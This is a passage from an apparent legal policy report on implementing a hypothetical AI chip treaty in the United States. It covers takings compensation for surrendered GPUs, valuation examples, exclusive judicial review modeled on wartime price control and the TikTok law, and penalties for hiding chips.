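The opponents who failed to stop the chemical weapons program in court did not own the weapons. Chip owners would be suing over their own property, and many would ask a judge to block the removal order until the case was over. The government's best answer is that the Constitution entitles them to money instead. The argument has four premises:

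1. The Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property for public use without just compensation. It does not forbid the taking itself.
2. Payment can come after the taking, if the owner has a reliable way to get it.
3. The Tucker Act of 1887 provides that way by letting owners sue the United States in what is now the Court of Federal Claims.
4. Judges do not grant injunctions when money is an adequate remedy.

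If all four hold, a judge should let the trucks leave with the chips, and the claims court can settle the price later.

### How the Supreme Court came to prefer money

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hurley, Secretary of War, v. Kincaid* (1932) is the plainest example of a right to compensation preventing an injunction. Kincaid owned a farm in the path of a planned floodway for the Mississippi River. Lower courts ordered work on the floodway to stop until the government bought the right to flood his land. The Supreme Court reversed because Kincaid could sue for compensation under the Tucker Act. Even if officials should have bought the right first, their only illegal act was failing to pay, which compensation would remedy.

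The closest precedent in scale is a 1974 law that moved the lines of bankrupt railroads in the Northeast and Midwest to a new company, Conrail. Creditors would get mostly Conrail stock, and the railroads had to keep running trains at a loss until the transfer. Penn Central, the largest, had lost about $851 million between mid-1970 and the end of 1973. A trial court blocked parts of the law, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed, 7–2, in the *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* (1974). It reasoned that creditors who were sure of fair value with interest had no constitutional right to more, and that the transfer might come too late to resolve the crisis if judges had to review the terms first. The government could make the same argument about delay when a treaty sets a 120-day deadline.

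*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) arose from an international agreement to free American hostages in Iran. The United States had agreed to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to a tribunal. An engineering company that Iran owed more than $3 million sued to stop the plan. The Supreme Court upheld it but left the company free to seek compensation under the Tucker Act if suspending its claim amounted to a taking.

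*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) concerned research data that pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency, which could use it when approving competitors' products. A trial court had permanently barred the agency from applying these rules, but the U.S. Supreme Court lifted the ban because Monsanto could go to arbitration and then sue for compensation under the Tucker Act. The Court also held that a taking can be for public use even if competitors benefit most directly. That holding would help the government if a small lab's chips ended up in a rival's data center.

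In *Preseault v. ICC* (1990), Vermont landowners challenged a law that let a city turn a disused rail line into a public trail. The U.S. Supreme Court held that they had to seek money under the Tucker Act before claiming an unconstitutional taking. The trail decision took effect in February 1986, and the claims court found no compensable taking in November 1992, according to ELR's *Preseault v. United States* (1992). It took until 1996 for an appeals court to rule that the government owed them compensation, a holding quoted in Fed Circuit Blog's *Preseault v. United States*. Chip owners might face a similar wait for compensation.

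The most recent of these cases, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Knick v. Township of Scott, Pennsylvania, et al* (2019), suggests that courts would not block a chip program if owners had a way to get compensation. Rose Mary Knick objected to a local rule that opened the graveyard on her farm to the public. The Court held, 5–4, that a government violates the Constitution as soon as it takes property without paying. But the majority added that courts will not stop a taking while compensation is available, and it expressly applied this to the federal government and the Tucker Act. Judges also will not set aside an otherwise lawful agency order merely because the owner is still waiting for payment.

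### When a court could still stop the program

An offer of compensation does not prevent an injunction when the official had no power to take the property. In 1952, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, although no statute allowed it. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against the seizure in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The Tucker Act is no substitute for an injunction in such cases because, under the railroad ruling, a taking that Congress has not authorized is not an act of the government, so the owner cannot recover in the claims court.

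Kincaid had conceded that the flood-control law was valid and covered his farm, but chip owners would dispute both points. If the law's threshold is 16 H100-equivalents and Commerce orders a company with only 10 H100s to surrender them, the company could probably get an injunction however much the government offered to pay, because the law wouldn't cover its chips. A President who tried to collect chips without any statute would be in the same position as Truman, whose seizure of the steel mills was blocked because no law authorized it.

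Courts have also struck down laws when a claim for compensation was pointless or unavailable. *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998) concerned a law that made former coal companies pay for retired miners' health care. Eastern, which had moved its coal business to a subsidiary in 1965, faced a bill of $50 million to $100 million. Four justices called this a taking and saw no point in sending Eastern to the claims court, because the Treasury would have to refund every dollar the company paid. Justice Kennedy cast the fifth vote against the law on due process grounds. Congress should therefore be careful about charging chip owners for the program, especially if the charge depends on what they did before the treaty.

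In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies disclose their products' ingredients. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, attributes the ruling to the law's lack of any way to compensate the companies. The Tucker Act covers only claims against the United States, so a state that passed its own chip law would need its own compensation procedure.

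Owners could also argue that money is an inadequate remedy because a chip treaty might make it illegal or impossible to replace their servers. The government could reply that Kincaid's farm could not be exactly replaced either, yet the Court left him to sue for money. That reply is fairly strong, though no court has considered it for a business that cannot lawfully replace its equipment.

Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority in *Knick* but called the government's position an untenable "sue me" approach. In his view, the government has no authority to take property unless it pays before or at the time of the taking. No other justice joined his opinion, and he agreed that injunctions are unavailable when another remedy is adequate. But early payment would also protect the program if more justices adopted his view.

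Compulsory surrender may not automatically be a taking. Marien's *TakeTok* describes older rulings that let the government ban contraband, or destroy property out of wartime necessity, without paying. If the government won by relying on these rulings, owners would get no compensation and could not use the Takings Clause to seek an injunction. They could still bring due process or free speech claims, which an offer of compensation would not resolve.

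### Keeping the Tucker Act available

The government's argument against an injunction fails if Congress accidentally bars chip owners from the claims court. In the railroad case, the government conceded that an injunction might be appropriate if the Tucker Act did not apply. The trial judges had thought that the law's spending limits ruled out further claims. The Supreme Court rejected their reasoning and held that owners can use the Tucker Act even if a statute does not mention it, unless Congress clearly withdraws that remedy.

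Spending limits are therefore fairly safe, but their wording matters. The law in *Preseault* allowed payments "under this Act" only if Congress had appropriated the money in advance. The Court reasoned that compensation for a taking would be paid under the Tucker Act instead, so the limit did not apply. A drafter who wrote "under this or any other law" might lose that protection.

A special compensation procedure can be more dangerous, because a court may treat it as the only one. The Lever Act of 1917 let the government requisition coal and other supplies during the First World War and sent disputes over the price to the district courts. In *Atwater & Co. v. United States* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Court of Claims could not hear suits for property taken under that provision.

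The treaty creates a further problem. Section 1502 of title 28 of the U.S. Code bars the claims court from hearing claims that depend on a treaty, unless Congress provides otherwise. The government conceded in *Dames & Moore* that this did not block the company's claim, and the Court agreed. But a chip owner's claim would come from a statute written to carry out a treaty, so Congress should remove the doubt. A clause could read:

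> (a) Nothing in this Act, including any price list, spending limit or arbitration procedure, withdraws or limits an owner's right to sue for just compensation under section 1491 of title 28, United States Code.
>
> (b) Section 1502 of title 28 does not bar such a suit.
>
> (c) If an official of the United States or an inspector under the treaty takes property while carrying out this Act, the United States is liable as if Congress had authorized the taking, even if the official or inspector misapplied the Act.
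>
> (d) An owner who accepts part payment may sue for the rest.

Paragraph (c) would entitle an owner to compensation for chips lost because of an official's honest mistake. If the owner sued in time, the paragraph would not stop a judge from blocking an order that exceeded Commerce's powers.

### Section 103 and leaked secrets

Section 103 of the 1998 Act is its own compensation clause, and mainly addresses the fear that foreign inspectors would steal trade secrets. Under it, the claims court can hear claims over takings by American officials or OPCW employees, and district courts can also hear claims of up to $10,000. The section treats the actions of those officials and employees as acts of the United States for a public purpose, so the government cannot avoid paying by arguing that an inspector acted alone.

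A company must give the State Department a year's notice before suing, and that year does not count toward the deadline for filing suit. If the company has enough evidence of a leak, the burden of proof shifts to the government. The court decides whether the evidence is enough by considering how valuable the information was, whether it was available elsewhere, and whether similar technology appeared in other places a reasonable time after the inspection.

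The United States can then try to recover the money abroad. The Attorney General may sue a foreign country that refuses to pay for damage that one of its nationals caused while inspecting on its orders. Inspectors whose actions made the United States liable face sanctions for at least 10 years, including a freeze on their assets. A country that knowingly helped someone leak American business secrets faces at least five years of sanctions, such as a ban on its airlines landing in the United States. The President can waive the sanctions on countries for national security reasons.

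Shifting the burden of proof helps with leaks, because a company can rarely prove who copied a file. A company that has handed over 64 H100s does not need that help, because its pickup receipt shows who has the chips and only the price is in dispute. No foreign country would owe the United States anything for chips that the United States had agreed to collect, so the year set aside for diplomacy would only delay payment.

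A chip statute should therefore keep a version of section 103 for leaks and use a faster procedure for hardware. Senator Leahy worried in 1997 about weak leak claims. Congress could limit these by requiring a company to show that inspectors had access to the particular secret. Automatic sanctions would be risky in a treaty led by the United States and China because one leak could start a wider dispute, so Congress could let the President decide whether to impose them.

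*Monsanto* also affects what the statute should promise about confidentiality. ELR's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984) explains that trade secrets count as property under the Takings Clause and that the outcome depended on what the company could reasonably expect. Between 1972 and 1978 the law had promised to keep some data secret, so using that data for competitors could be a taking. Companies that submitted data after the law changed had no such promise. The chip declaration form should therefore tell owners exactly which information will go to the treaty body. Musser warns that some scholars would still object to requiring companies to give up secrets for a license.

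AI companies have begun to make such claims. In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish general information about their training data. Musser reports that a judge refused a preliminary injunction in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that the law threatened any trade secret. An appeal was pending in June.

### What 64 H100s are worth

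Suppose a company bought 64 H100s for $2 million in 2025 and surrenders them two years later. Suppose also that their market value fell by 30 percent per year until the treaty, then by another 60 percent when the treaty banned most training. The 60 percent figure is only an illustration, since demand for running existing models could support the price, especially if the treaty also restricted the supply of new chips.

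| Basis | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | 64 × $31,250 | $2,000,000 |
| Market value before the treaty | Two years of 30% decline | $980,000 |
| Market value after the ban | A further 60% decline | $392,000 |
| Lost rental | Three years' income after costs, in today's money | $965,000 |

The rental figure is based on each chip earning $2 an hour and costing $1 an hour to run, with this income falling by 30 percent a year and future income discounted by 15 percent a year. The figure comes close to the market value before the treaty because buyers pay for the income they expect, so an owner who receives the market value should not also collect the lost rental.

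Courts normally award market value at the time of the taking, so the purchase price is only evidence of that value. The harder choice is between $980,000 and $392,000. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the Supreme Court held that landowners could not profit from a rise in value that the government's own project had caused. In *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), the Court wrote that the government also should not benefit from a loss that its planned taking had caused. Owners would argue that the training ban and the collection of chips are one project, which would make $980,000 the correct figure.

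Under this rule, owners must still bear the ordinary decline in value as faster chips reach the market. The government could also argue that the rule does not cover the training ban because the ban is a separate regulation. It could cite *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp.* (1950), in which the Court let the government pay the legal ceiling price for pepper that the Army had requisitioned, even though price controls had kept that price down. A court could reasonably decide the chip question either way.

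Congress can avoid much of this dispute by choosing to pay owners what their chips were worth before the treaty. The statute could use average prices over the 90 days before the two governments announced negotiations. Speculators might then buy chips cheaply after the announcement and claim the old price, so anyone who bought after it should get no more than they paid. These rules could guide the government's offers but could not bind a court because, according to the railroad ruling, Congress cannot conclusively settle what compensation is just, either by fixing the amount or by dictating the method.

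Compensation is measured differently when a government takes property for temporary use. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years during and after the Second World War. The Supreme Court held that the company was due a fair rent. It also allowed compensation for lost customers, because the Army had taken the company's only plant and left it unable to serve them.

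If the government used the 64 chips for 120 days and returned them, renting them in the cloud for that time would have cost about $369,000 at $2 per chip per hour. The government would answer that half of that price covers power, space and staff, and offer $184,000 for the bare hardware. A cloud company could also cite *Kimball* to claim compensation for lost customers, but the case would help it less if the government only stored the chips, because the Army in *Kimball* had run the laundry it took.

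### Paying owners quickly

A published price list is the fastest way to make offers. Commerce could list a price for each chip model and age, and owners could multiply it by the number of chips they surrendered. The list would sometimes misprice hardware, such as servers with unusually fast connections, so owners must be able to refuse the offer.

Arbitration would handle unusual equipment better. *Knick* confirms that Congress can require owners to use such a procedure before they sue. Musser argues that arbitration also makes a court less likely to strike down the whole statute or second-guess the price in a particular case. But companies challenged the pesticide law's arbitration system in *Thomas v. Union Carbide* (1985), including one that thought its award was too low. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the system, but under it companies paid each other. When the government pays for a taking,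 Congress should let owners go to the claims court after arbitration.

Part payment on the day of collection would do the most to answer Justice Thomas's objection. The Lever Act paid an owner who rejected the government's price 75 percent of it and let the owner sue for more. A chip statute could combine all three methods:

1. Commerce offers the list price, which for the 64 chips might be $980,000.
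2. When officials collect the chips, the owner receives 75 percent, or $735,000.
3. An owner who accepts the offer gets the other $245,000 within 30 days and gives up further claims.
4. An owner who refuses goes to arbitration, which must end within 90 days, and can then sue.

The government would pay interest on any amount it still owed, and an owner would have to repay any excess if the final award was below $735,000. The main drawback is that officials might pay the wrong person. A lender may have a claim on the chips, so if the declaration names a lender, the government should hold the money unless that lender agrees to its release.

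### The national bill

Nobody has published a count of the chips in the United States that a treaty would cover. We assume that there are 10 million, about half of the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide, and that 500,000 of them are at smaller sites and must move. We also assume that an average chip is worth $15,000 before the treaty and $6,000 after the ban, roughly the same values as in the example of 64 H100s.

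| What the government pays for | At the value before the treaty | At the value after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 chips that must move | $7.5 billion | $3 billion |
| Those chips, plus the lost value of 9.5 million monitored chips | $93 billion | $3 billion |
| All 10 million chips | $150 billion | $60 billion |

The lower figure in the middle row assumes that courts would not make the government pay for the effects of the ban itself. The real totals could be much higher, because many newer chips cost more than an H100. At 5 percent interest, a two-year delay would add about $770 million to the $7.5 billion bill. The table leaves out the costs of moving, storage and staff.

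Court awards would come from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation that pays most judgments against the United States. The *Preseault* ruling confirms that the fund covers Tucker Act awards for takings, so Congress would not have to vote on each one. GAO's *Judgment Fund and Law Enforcement Seizure Claims* (1995) states that the fund can also pay awards for seized property that the government fails to return in good condition. Such awards could help owners whose chips are damaged in storage.

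The Judgment Fund generally pays for lawsuits and settlements, not purchases, so offers from the price list, part payments and arbitration awards would need a separate appropriation. Under the assumptions above, Congress should set aside about $8 billion before the treaty takes effect. If it set nothing aside, owners would have to sue one by one, and the Judgment Fund would eventually pay them with interest.

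## Sending challenges to one court

A right to compensation makes injunctions harder to get, but owners could still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or that the statute is unconstitutional. Unless Congress provides otherwise, they could usually bring those claims in their home district or in Washington. The country has 94 federal district courts, so Commerce might have to defend the same rule before dozens of judges during the treaty's 120 days.

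### How ordinary review would work

Suppose the company with 24 H100s receives an order to send them to a monitored facility. It sues in its local district court and asks for a preliminary injunction. The judge considers whether the company is likely to win, whether it would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, how that harm compares with the harm an injunction would cause the government, and where the public interest lies. The losing side can appeal to a regional court of appeals and then ask the Supreme Court to step in. A ruling for the government in Texas does not bind a judge in California, who can block the same rule.

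Until 2025, one judge could also stop a federal program nationwide. *Trump v. CASA* (2025) largely ended that practice. The case arose from President Trump's order of January 20, 2025, which denied citizenship to some children born in the United States. Three federal judges found the order unconstitutional and blocked it for everyone (Manes, *SCOTUS Grants Government Partial Stay in Birthright Citizenship Case*, 2025). On June 27 the Supreme Court held, 6–3, that judges should protect only the parties to a case (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Calls Universal Injunctions Into Doubt*, 2025). Judges may grant "complete relief to each plaintiff with standing to sue" but nothing broader (Washington Examiner, *Supreme Court limits nationwide injunctions in Trump birthright citizenship case*).

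The ruling came 158 days after the President's order, and it decided only how far the injunctions reached, not whether the order was lawful. A chip dispute that took as long would run more than a month past the treaty deadline, even if the owner sued on the first day.

CASA would still help the government against small owners, since an injunction for one lab would protect only that lab's chips. It would help much less against the largest owners. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, so an injunction covering just one of them could keep a large part of the American total out of the program.

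Owners have other routes to broad relief. In a class action, a few plaintiffs sue for everyone in the same position. Thirteen days after CASA, a federal judge in New Hampshire blocked the citizenship order again, this time for a nationwide class of affected children. A trade association can sue on behalf of its members. The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to "set aside" unlawful agency rules, and many judges have taken this to mean canceling a rule for everyone. The Supreme Court did not decide in CASA whether they were right. This route would not work against a freeze that Congress wrote into the implementing statute.

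### Four ways to limit lawsuits

Congress can combine four tools to control where and when owners sue. It has used them in different combinations before.

| Tool | Price control, 1942 | The 1998 Act | TikTok law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One court hears every challenge | Yes, a new Emergency Court of Appeals | No | Yes, the D.C. Circuit |
| Owners must sue by a deadline | 60 days to protest, then 30 days to sue | None for constitutional challenges | 165 days for the law, 90 days for decisions under it |
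| No court may suspend the rule during the case | Yes | No | No |
| Defendants cannot argue later that the rule was invalid | Yes | Only when the government sues to collect a civil penalty | No express bar |

### Wartime price control

The Emergency Price Control Act of 1942 let a federal Price Administrator set maximum prices to prevent wartime inflation. A business that objected first had to file a protest with the Administrator. If the protest failed, the business could sue in the Emergency Court of Appeals, which could overturn a price rule only if it was unlawful or arbitrary. An overturned rule stayed in force for another 30 days, or longer if the government took the case to the Supreme Court.

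In *Lockerty v. Phillips* (1943), meat wholesalers in New Jersey skipped the protest and asked an ordinary district court to stop prosecutors from enforcing the maximum price of beef. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them. It reasoned that the Constitution lets Congress decide whether to create lower federal courts at all, so Congress can also decide which of them may issue injunctions. The wholesalers still had a court that could hear their challenge, because the Emergency Court could rule on the constitutionality of the Act itself.

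The wholesalers also challenged the ban on suspending a rule during a case. The Court did not have to decide whether the ban was valid, because the Act had a severability clause that would preserve the exclusive court even if the ban were struck down.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled on the remaining tools in *Yakus v. United States* (1944). Within eight days of the regulation, Albert Yakus and other Massachusetts meat sellers had charged more than the maximum price for beef. At their trial they offered to prove that no wholesaler, however efficient, could sell at the legal price without losing money. The judge excluded this evidence, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions, 6–3, because the sellers had never filed a protest.

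The Court considered 60 days a reasonable time to protest and cited earlier cases that had accepted periods as short as 10 days. It also accepted the ban on suspending price rules. It reasoned that an injunction had never been strictly a matter of right and that a judge could refuse one to protect the public, so Congress could make the same choice in advance. The Court noted that Congress had wanted to avoid litigation in 85 district courts and 11 courts of appeals, which could have left prices frozen in one region and rising in another.

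A chip owner would have a better argument than the butchers, because a removal order forces the owner to hand over the servers, while price control did not force anyone to sell. A wholesaler who objected to the price could stop selling beef until the Emergency Court ruled. The Administrator could also suspend a price rule while a challenge was pending, and the Supreme Court relied on that power. Congress could give Commerce a similar power to suspend removal orders in hardship cases.

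Whether the owner could get the chips back matters even more. A court would probably look harder at a ban on interim relief (temporary protection during a case) if the order were to destroy chips rather than move them, because the government can't return chips that it has shredded by mistake. This is especially likely when storage would serve almost as well. However, *Yakus* cited a case that let Virginia order owners to destroy cedar trees without compensation to protect apple orchards from disease.

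Justice Owen Roberts, dissenting, called review in the Emergency Court "a solemn farce". He found 31 decisions by the court, and 28 of them dismissed the complaint while three sent the case back to the Administrator. A business also had to submit its evidence before it learned what the Administrator had relied on. Commerce could address part of Roberts's objection by attaching its evidence to each order. For most owners, that evidence would be a list of chips and their ratings.

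Justice Wiley Rutledge's dissent is harder to answer. He accepted the exclusive court and the ban on interim relief, but not that Congress could make judges convict people of violating a regulation while forbidding those judges to consider whether it was constitutional. He gave the example of a regulation that set a lower maximum price for merchants of one race or religion. A merchant who missed the 60-day deadline to challenge it would have no defense at trial. The majority left open whether a defendant could challenge a regulation that was unconstitutional on its face.

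Three months after the ruling, Congress softened the rule by letting defendants ask the trial court for permission to take their objections to the Emergency Court. A chip statute could copy that procedure, which lets a single court decide the legal question without forcing the trial judge to ignore it.

The Emergency Court lasted much longer than Congress had planned. The price control law was due to expire in June 1943, but Congress renewed it and gave the court more work, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Emergency Court of Appeals, 1942-1962*. The court heard its last case in 1961.

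### Later doubts about barring a defense

The U.S. Supreme Court has since become less willing to bar people from challenging a rule when someone enforces it against them. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp* (2025), a chiropractic practice had sued under a federal law over unwanted advertisements sent to it by fax. While the case was pending, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the law did not cover faxes received through online services. The lower courts treated that ruling as binding because the Hobbs Act, a 1950 statute, gives courts of appeals "exclusive jurisdiction" over challenges to the commission's orders and allows only 60 days to bring them.

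The Supreme Court reversed, 6–3. It held that the Hobbs Act controls which courts may hear a lawsuit against the order itself, but leaves district judges free to decide in a later case whether the agency read the law correctly. If Congress wants to prevent that, it must do so expressly. Under the Clean Air Act, for example, certain agency actions "shall not be subject to judicial review" in enforcement cases. According to the Federalist Society's summary, Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues dissented, relying on the words "exclusive jurisdiction".

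The majority distinguished *Yakus* partly by its wording. The 1942 law had one sentence giving the Emergency Court exclusive jurisdiction and another forbidding every other court to "consider" whether a price rule was valid. The Hobbs Act has only the first kind of sentence. A chip statute therefore needs both kinds to bar the defense.

But wording may not be enough. The majority also stressed that price control was a wartime measure, and warned that barring a defense could violate due process for people who did not exist, or had no good reason to sue, when the agency acted. The company with 12 H100s would be in that position after an emergency cut in the threshold, because it could hardly have known to challenge a rule that did not yet cover it. Its time to sue should start only when it becomes covered and receives notice.

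### The TikTok law

The best recent test of exclusive review is a 2024 law meant to force the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. If ByteDance did not sell, app stores and internet hosting companies would have to stop supporting the app 270 days after enactment. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could hear a challenge to the law. The Supreme Court dates below come mainly from SCOTUSblog's *Firebaugh v. Garland*, the docket of a related case brought by TikTok users.

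| Date | Step | Days after enactment |
|---|---|---|
| April 24, 2024 | The law takes effect, starting the 270 days | 0 |
| May 7, 2024 | TikTok and ByteDance sue | 13 |
| September 16, 2024 | The D.C. Circuit hears argument | 145 |
| October 6, 2024 | Last day to challenge the law | 165 |
| December 6, 2024 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the law | 226 |
| December 18, 2024 | The Supreme Court sets the case for argument | 238 |
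| January 10, 2025 | The Supreme Court hears argument | 261 |
| January 17, 2025 | The Supreme Court upholds the law | 268 |
| January 19, 2025 | The ban begins | 270 |

The clause worked very well in one respect, because no district judge blocked the law and no two courts disagreed about it. The D.C. Circuit rejected all the constitutional challenges, and the Supreme Court treated TikTok's emergency request as a full appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*.

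The 165-day deadline for suing had little effect because TikTok already wanted to sue quickly. It would lose its American business on a fixed date, and both it and the Justice Department asked the D.C. Circuit to rule by December 6. If TikTok had waited until the last permitted day, only 105 days would have remained before the ban. Chip owners who expected a court to suspend the order during the case would have an incentive to sue late, so the statute should give them much less time.

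Even with exclusive review and cooperation over the schedule, the TikTok case took more than twice as long as the 120 days in the draft agreement. The main constitutional challenge to a chip statute should therefore be finished before the treaty enters into force. If that challenge took as long as TikTok's, Congress would have to pass the statute about nine months before the treaty does so.

Federal courts generally decline to hear a challenge to a duty that may never apply, so they might find a removal power that depends on a future treaty too uncertain to review. Congress could make a live dispute more likely by starting some duties, such as declarations, on the day of enactment, but a court might still decide only whether those duties were valid and leave the removal power for later.

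Ordinary courts have sometimes been faster. In the 1952 steel seizure case, the Supreme Court ruled 55 days after President Truman seized the mills, because it accepted the case before the appeals court ruled. Congress can ask the justices to hurry, but drafters cannot count on the same treatment for every chip case.

The government's win in court put the TikTok law into effect only briefly. The app went dark in the United States and soon came back, as Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025) describes. On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he later extended the pause several times. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days. To use it, the President had to certify to Congress that there was a path to a sale, significant progress toward it and binding agreements to complete it, according to the Congressional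 Research Service (2025). Trump had not made that certification. ByteDance did not complete a deal until January 2026.

No review clause can prevent that kind of delay, because courts rarely order the executive branch to bring a case. Under a chip treaty, the other government would see only that American chips had not moved. The TikTok law still had some effect on cautious companies. It threatened app stores and hosting companies with penalties of up to $5,000 per user, which could total $850 billion for 170 million users. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores until mid-February because a later administration might have decided to enforce the law. A freeze with heavy penalties might likewise keep large chip owners from selling their hardware even if the President stopped enforcing it.

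### Section 503 of the 1998 Act

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act took a milder approach. Section 503 let anyone subject to a search challenge the constitutionality of the Act in a district court. The judge had to put the case ahead of nearly all other civil cases, and the full court of appeals, rather than the usual three-judge panel, had to hear any appeal promptly.

Giving these cases priority saves time in each court but leaves many courts involved. Owners could still sue in several districts and win in some of them. Skipping the three-judge panel and going straight to the full appeals court removes one possible round of appeal, but gathering every judge is slow in the largest circuits. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has 29 active judgeships.

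The priority also expired early. It covered the calendar year of enactment and the next two, so it ended on December 31, 2000. Industry inspections began only in May 2000, so inspected companies had less than eight months to use the priority. If Congress adopted a similar rule for chips, the period should start when the treaty enters into force.

### What an exclusive-review clause has to name

A clause that covers only "orders" will probably leave some constitutional claims in the district courts. In *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023), the Federal Trade Commission had started a case before its own judge to undo a merger by Axon, a police equipment maker. The statute let companies challenge the commission's final orders in a court of appeals. Before the commission issued an order, Axon sued in a district court, arguing that the commission's judges had too much protection from removal and that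 one agency should not both prosecute and decide a case.

All nine justices agreed that Axon's suit could go ahead. The majority reasoned that if Axon was right, the proceeding itself would harm the company, and a court of appeals could not undo that harm afterward. Axon's claims were also unrelated to the merger and outside the commission's expertise. A chip owner who argued that the official who signed its order was not validly appointed could rely on the same reasoning.

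The D.C. Circuit reached a similar result over hazardous waste in *General Electric Co. v. EPA* (2004). The Superfund law postpones court review of a cleanup order until the government enforces it or a company sues to recover its costs. General Electric sued, arguing that the whole system of orders denied due process. A district judge dismissed the case, but the appeals court revived it because the clause covered only challenges to particular cleanups and orders, and the company was challenging the statute itself. General Electric lost on the merits in 2010, ten years after it sued.

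The TikTok law avoided this gap by covering "any challenge to this Act" and letting challengers go straight to the D.C. Circuit. Congress has fairly broad power to move a constitutional claim to another court in this way. If it tried to prevent every court from hearing the claim, judges would demand much clearer wording and might find the clause unconstitutional anyway.

A single court has also become more valuable since *Loper Bright*, the 2024 ruling that ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. If owners could sue anywhere, each district judge could decide for themselves when two sets of chips are "in the same place", and the definition of a covered cluster might differ between Oregon and Virginia.

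*Loper Bright* also recognized that Congress may expressly give an agency the power to define a term. The court then checks that the agency stayed within that power and reasoned properly. Congress could therefore expressly authorize the Secretary of Commerce to define when chips are "in the same place", within stated limits on distance.

### Terms for the statute

A review section for chips could contain these rules:

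1. Only the D.C. Circuit may hear a challenge to the Act or to anything done under it, including a claim about the appointment or removal of officials. Claims for money go to the Court of Federal Claims.
2. An owner must challenge the Act within 60 days of enactment, and an order within 10 days of receiving it. For someone who becomes covered later, both periods start when Commerce gives notice.
3. The court must rule on an order within 30 days after the owner sues.
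4. No court may suspend an order to move chips before that ruling. If a judge finds this ban invalid, a court may suspend the order for up to 30 days. Courts may suspend an order to destroy chips for as long as the case lasts.
5. No other court may consider whether an order is valid, but a defendant who had no fair chance to sue earlier may take the question to the D.C. Circuit.

*Miller v. French* (2000) gives some support to the fallback in the fourth rule. The case concerned a law that automatically suspended an existing injunction over prison conditions if a judge did not rule in time on a request to end it. The Supreme Court held that this did not violate the separation of powers, but left open whether a very short time limit could deny due process.

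### A calendar for one chip order

Suppose that on day 40 Commerce orders the company to hand over its 24 chips, and plans to collect them on day 60. In the calendar below, the owner wins in the lower courts and the Supreme Court then sides with the government.

| Step | Ordinary review | One court that may suspend the order | One court that may not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce issues the order and notifies the treaty body | Day 40 | Day 40 | Day 40 |
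| The owner sues | Day 47 | Day 50 | Day 50 |
| A judge blocks the pickup | Day 50 | Day 50 | Not allowed |
| First full ruling, for the owner | Day 78 | Day 80 | Day 80 |
| An appeals court refuses to lift the injunction | Day 95 | No such step | No such step |
| The government asks the Supreme Court to step in | Day 98 | Day 83 | Day 83 |
| The Supreme Court rules for the government | Day 128 | Day 113 | Day 113 |
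| The chips leave | Day 128 | Day 113 | Day 60 |

Most of these intervals are guesses. Day 78 follows from existing court rules, which limit a temporary restraining order to 14 days and normally allow one extension of the same length. The 10 days to sue and 30 days to rule come from the proposed terms. Allowing 30 days for the Supreme Court is optimistic for a difficult case, since the CASA ruling came more than three months after the government's request. The calendar also depends on the treaty body accepting the notice from day 40. If it required a new 14-day notice after the ruling, the chips would leave too late in both cases, on day 142 under ordinary review and day 127 under the middle column.

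The last column depends on a rule borrowed from price control, under which a ruling for the owner would not take effect until the Supreme Court had finished with the case. The chips would stay in storage until then. If the owner won in the end, the government would return the chips and pay the owner for the time they could not be used.

For a single order, an exclusive court saves only about two weeks in this calendar. If the government won the first ruling, the chips could leave at around day 80 under either system. The ban on suspending the order saves much more time, though owners would challenge that part hardest.

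The exclusive court matters more when many owners sue. If one in 10 of 2,000 covered sites led to a lawsuit, Commerce would face 200 cases. Under ordinary review, Commerce could win on a question in one district and have to argue the same question again in another. The D.C. Circuit could decide the shared questions once, but it has only 11 active judgeships and does not hold trials, so Commerce's independent reviewer would have to settle most disputes over chip counts first. Congress could also let the Chief Justice assign judges from other courts to help, as it did for the Emergency Court. That court's judges traveled the country so that businesses did not all have to come to Washington.

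The 30-day limit on the first ruling is the least certain part of the plan. The D.C. Circuit took 213 days to decide TikTok's suit. At that pace, the owner who sued on day 50 would get its first ruling on day 263.

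## Criminal penalties, fines and forfeiture

Some owners will hide their chips instead of suing. The statute needs penalties severe enough to deter them, but its response to minor violations, such as a university filing its form a week late, must be proportionate.

### Grading the conduct

Section 501 of the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, 1998) allows a fine of up to $5,000 for willfully failing to keep a record or file a report. Obstructing an inspection carries a fine of up to $25,000, and each day counts as a new violation. By 2025, inflation adjustments had raised these maximums to about $9,600 and $48,000. Knowingly violating either rule is also a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison.

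Under the text in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *General Provisions*, anyone who makes, owns or uses a chemical weapon can be imprisoned for "any term of years", or face life imprisonment or death if the offense kills someone. The Attorney General can also sue for up to $100,000 per violation. The Act sets no separate penalty for a false declaration, so prosecutors would probably use the general federal law on false statements, which allows up to five years in prison.

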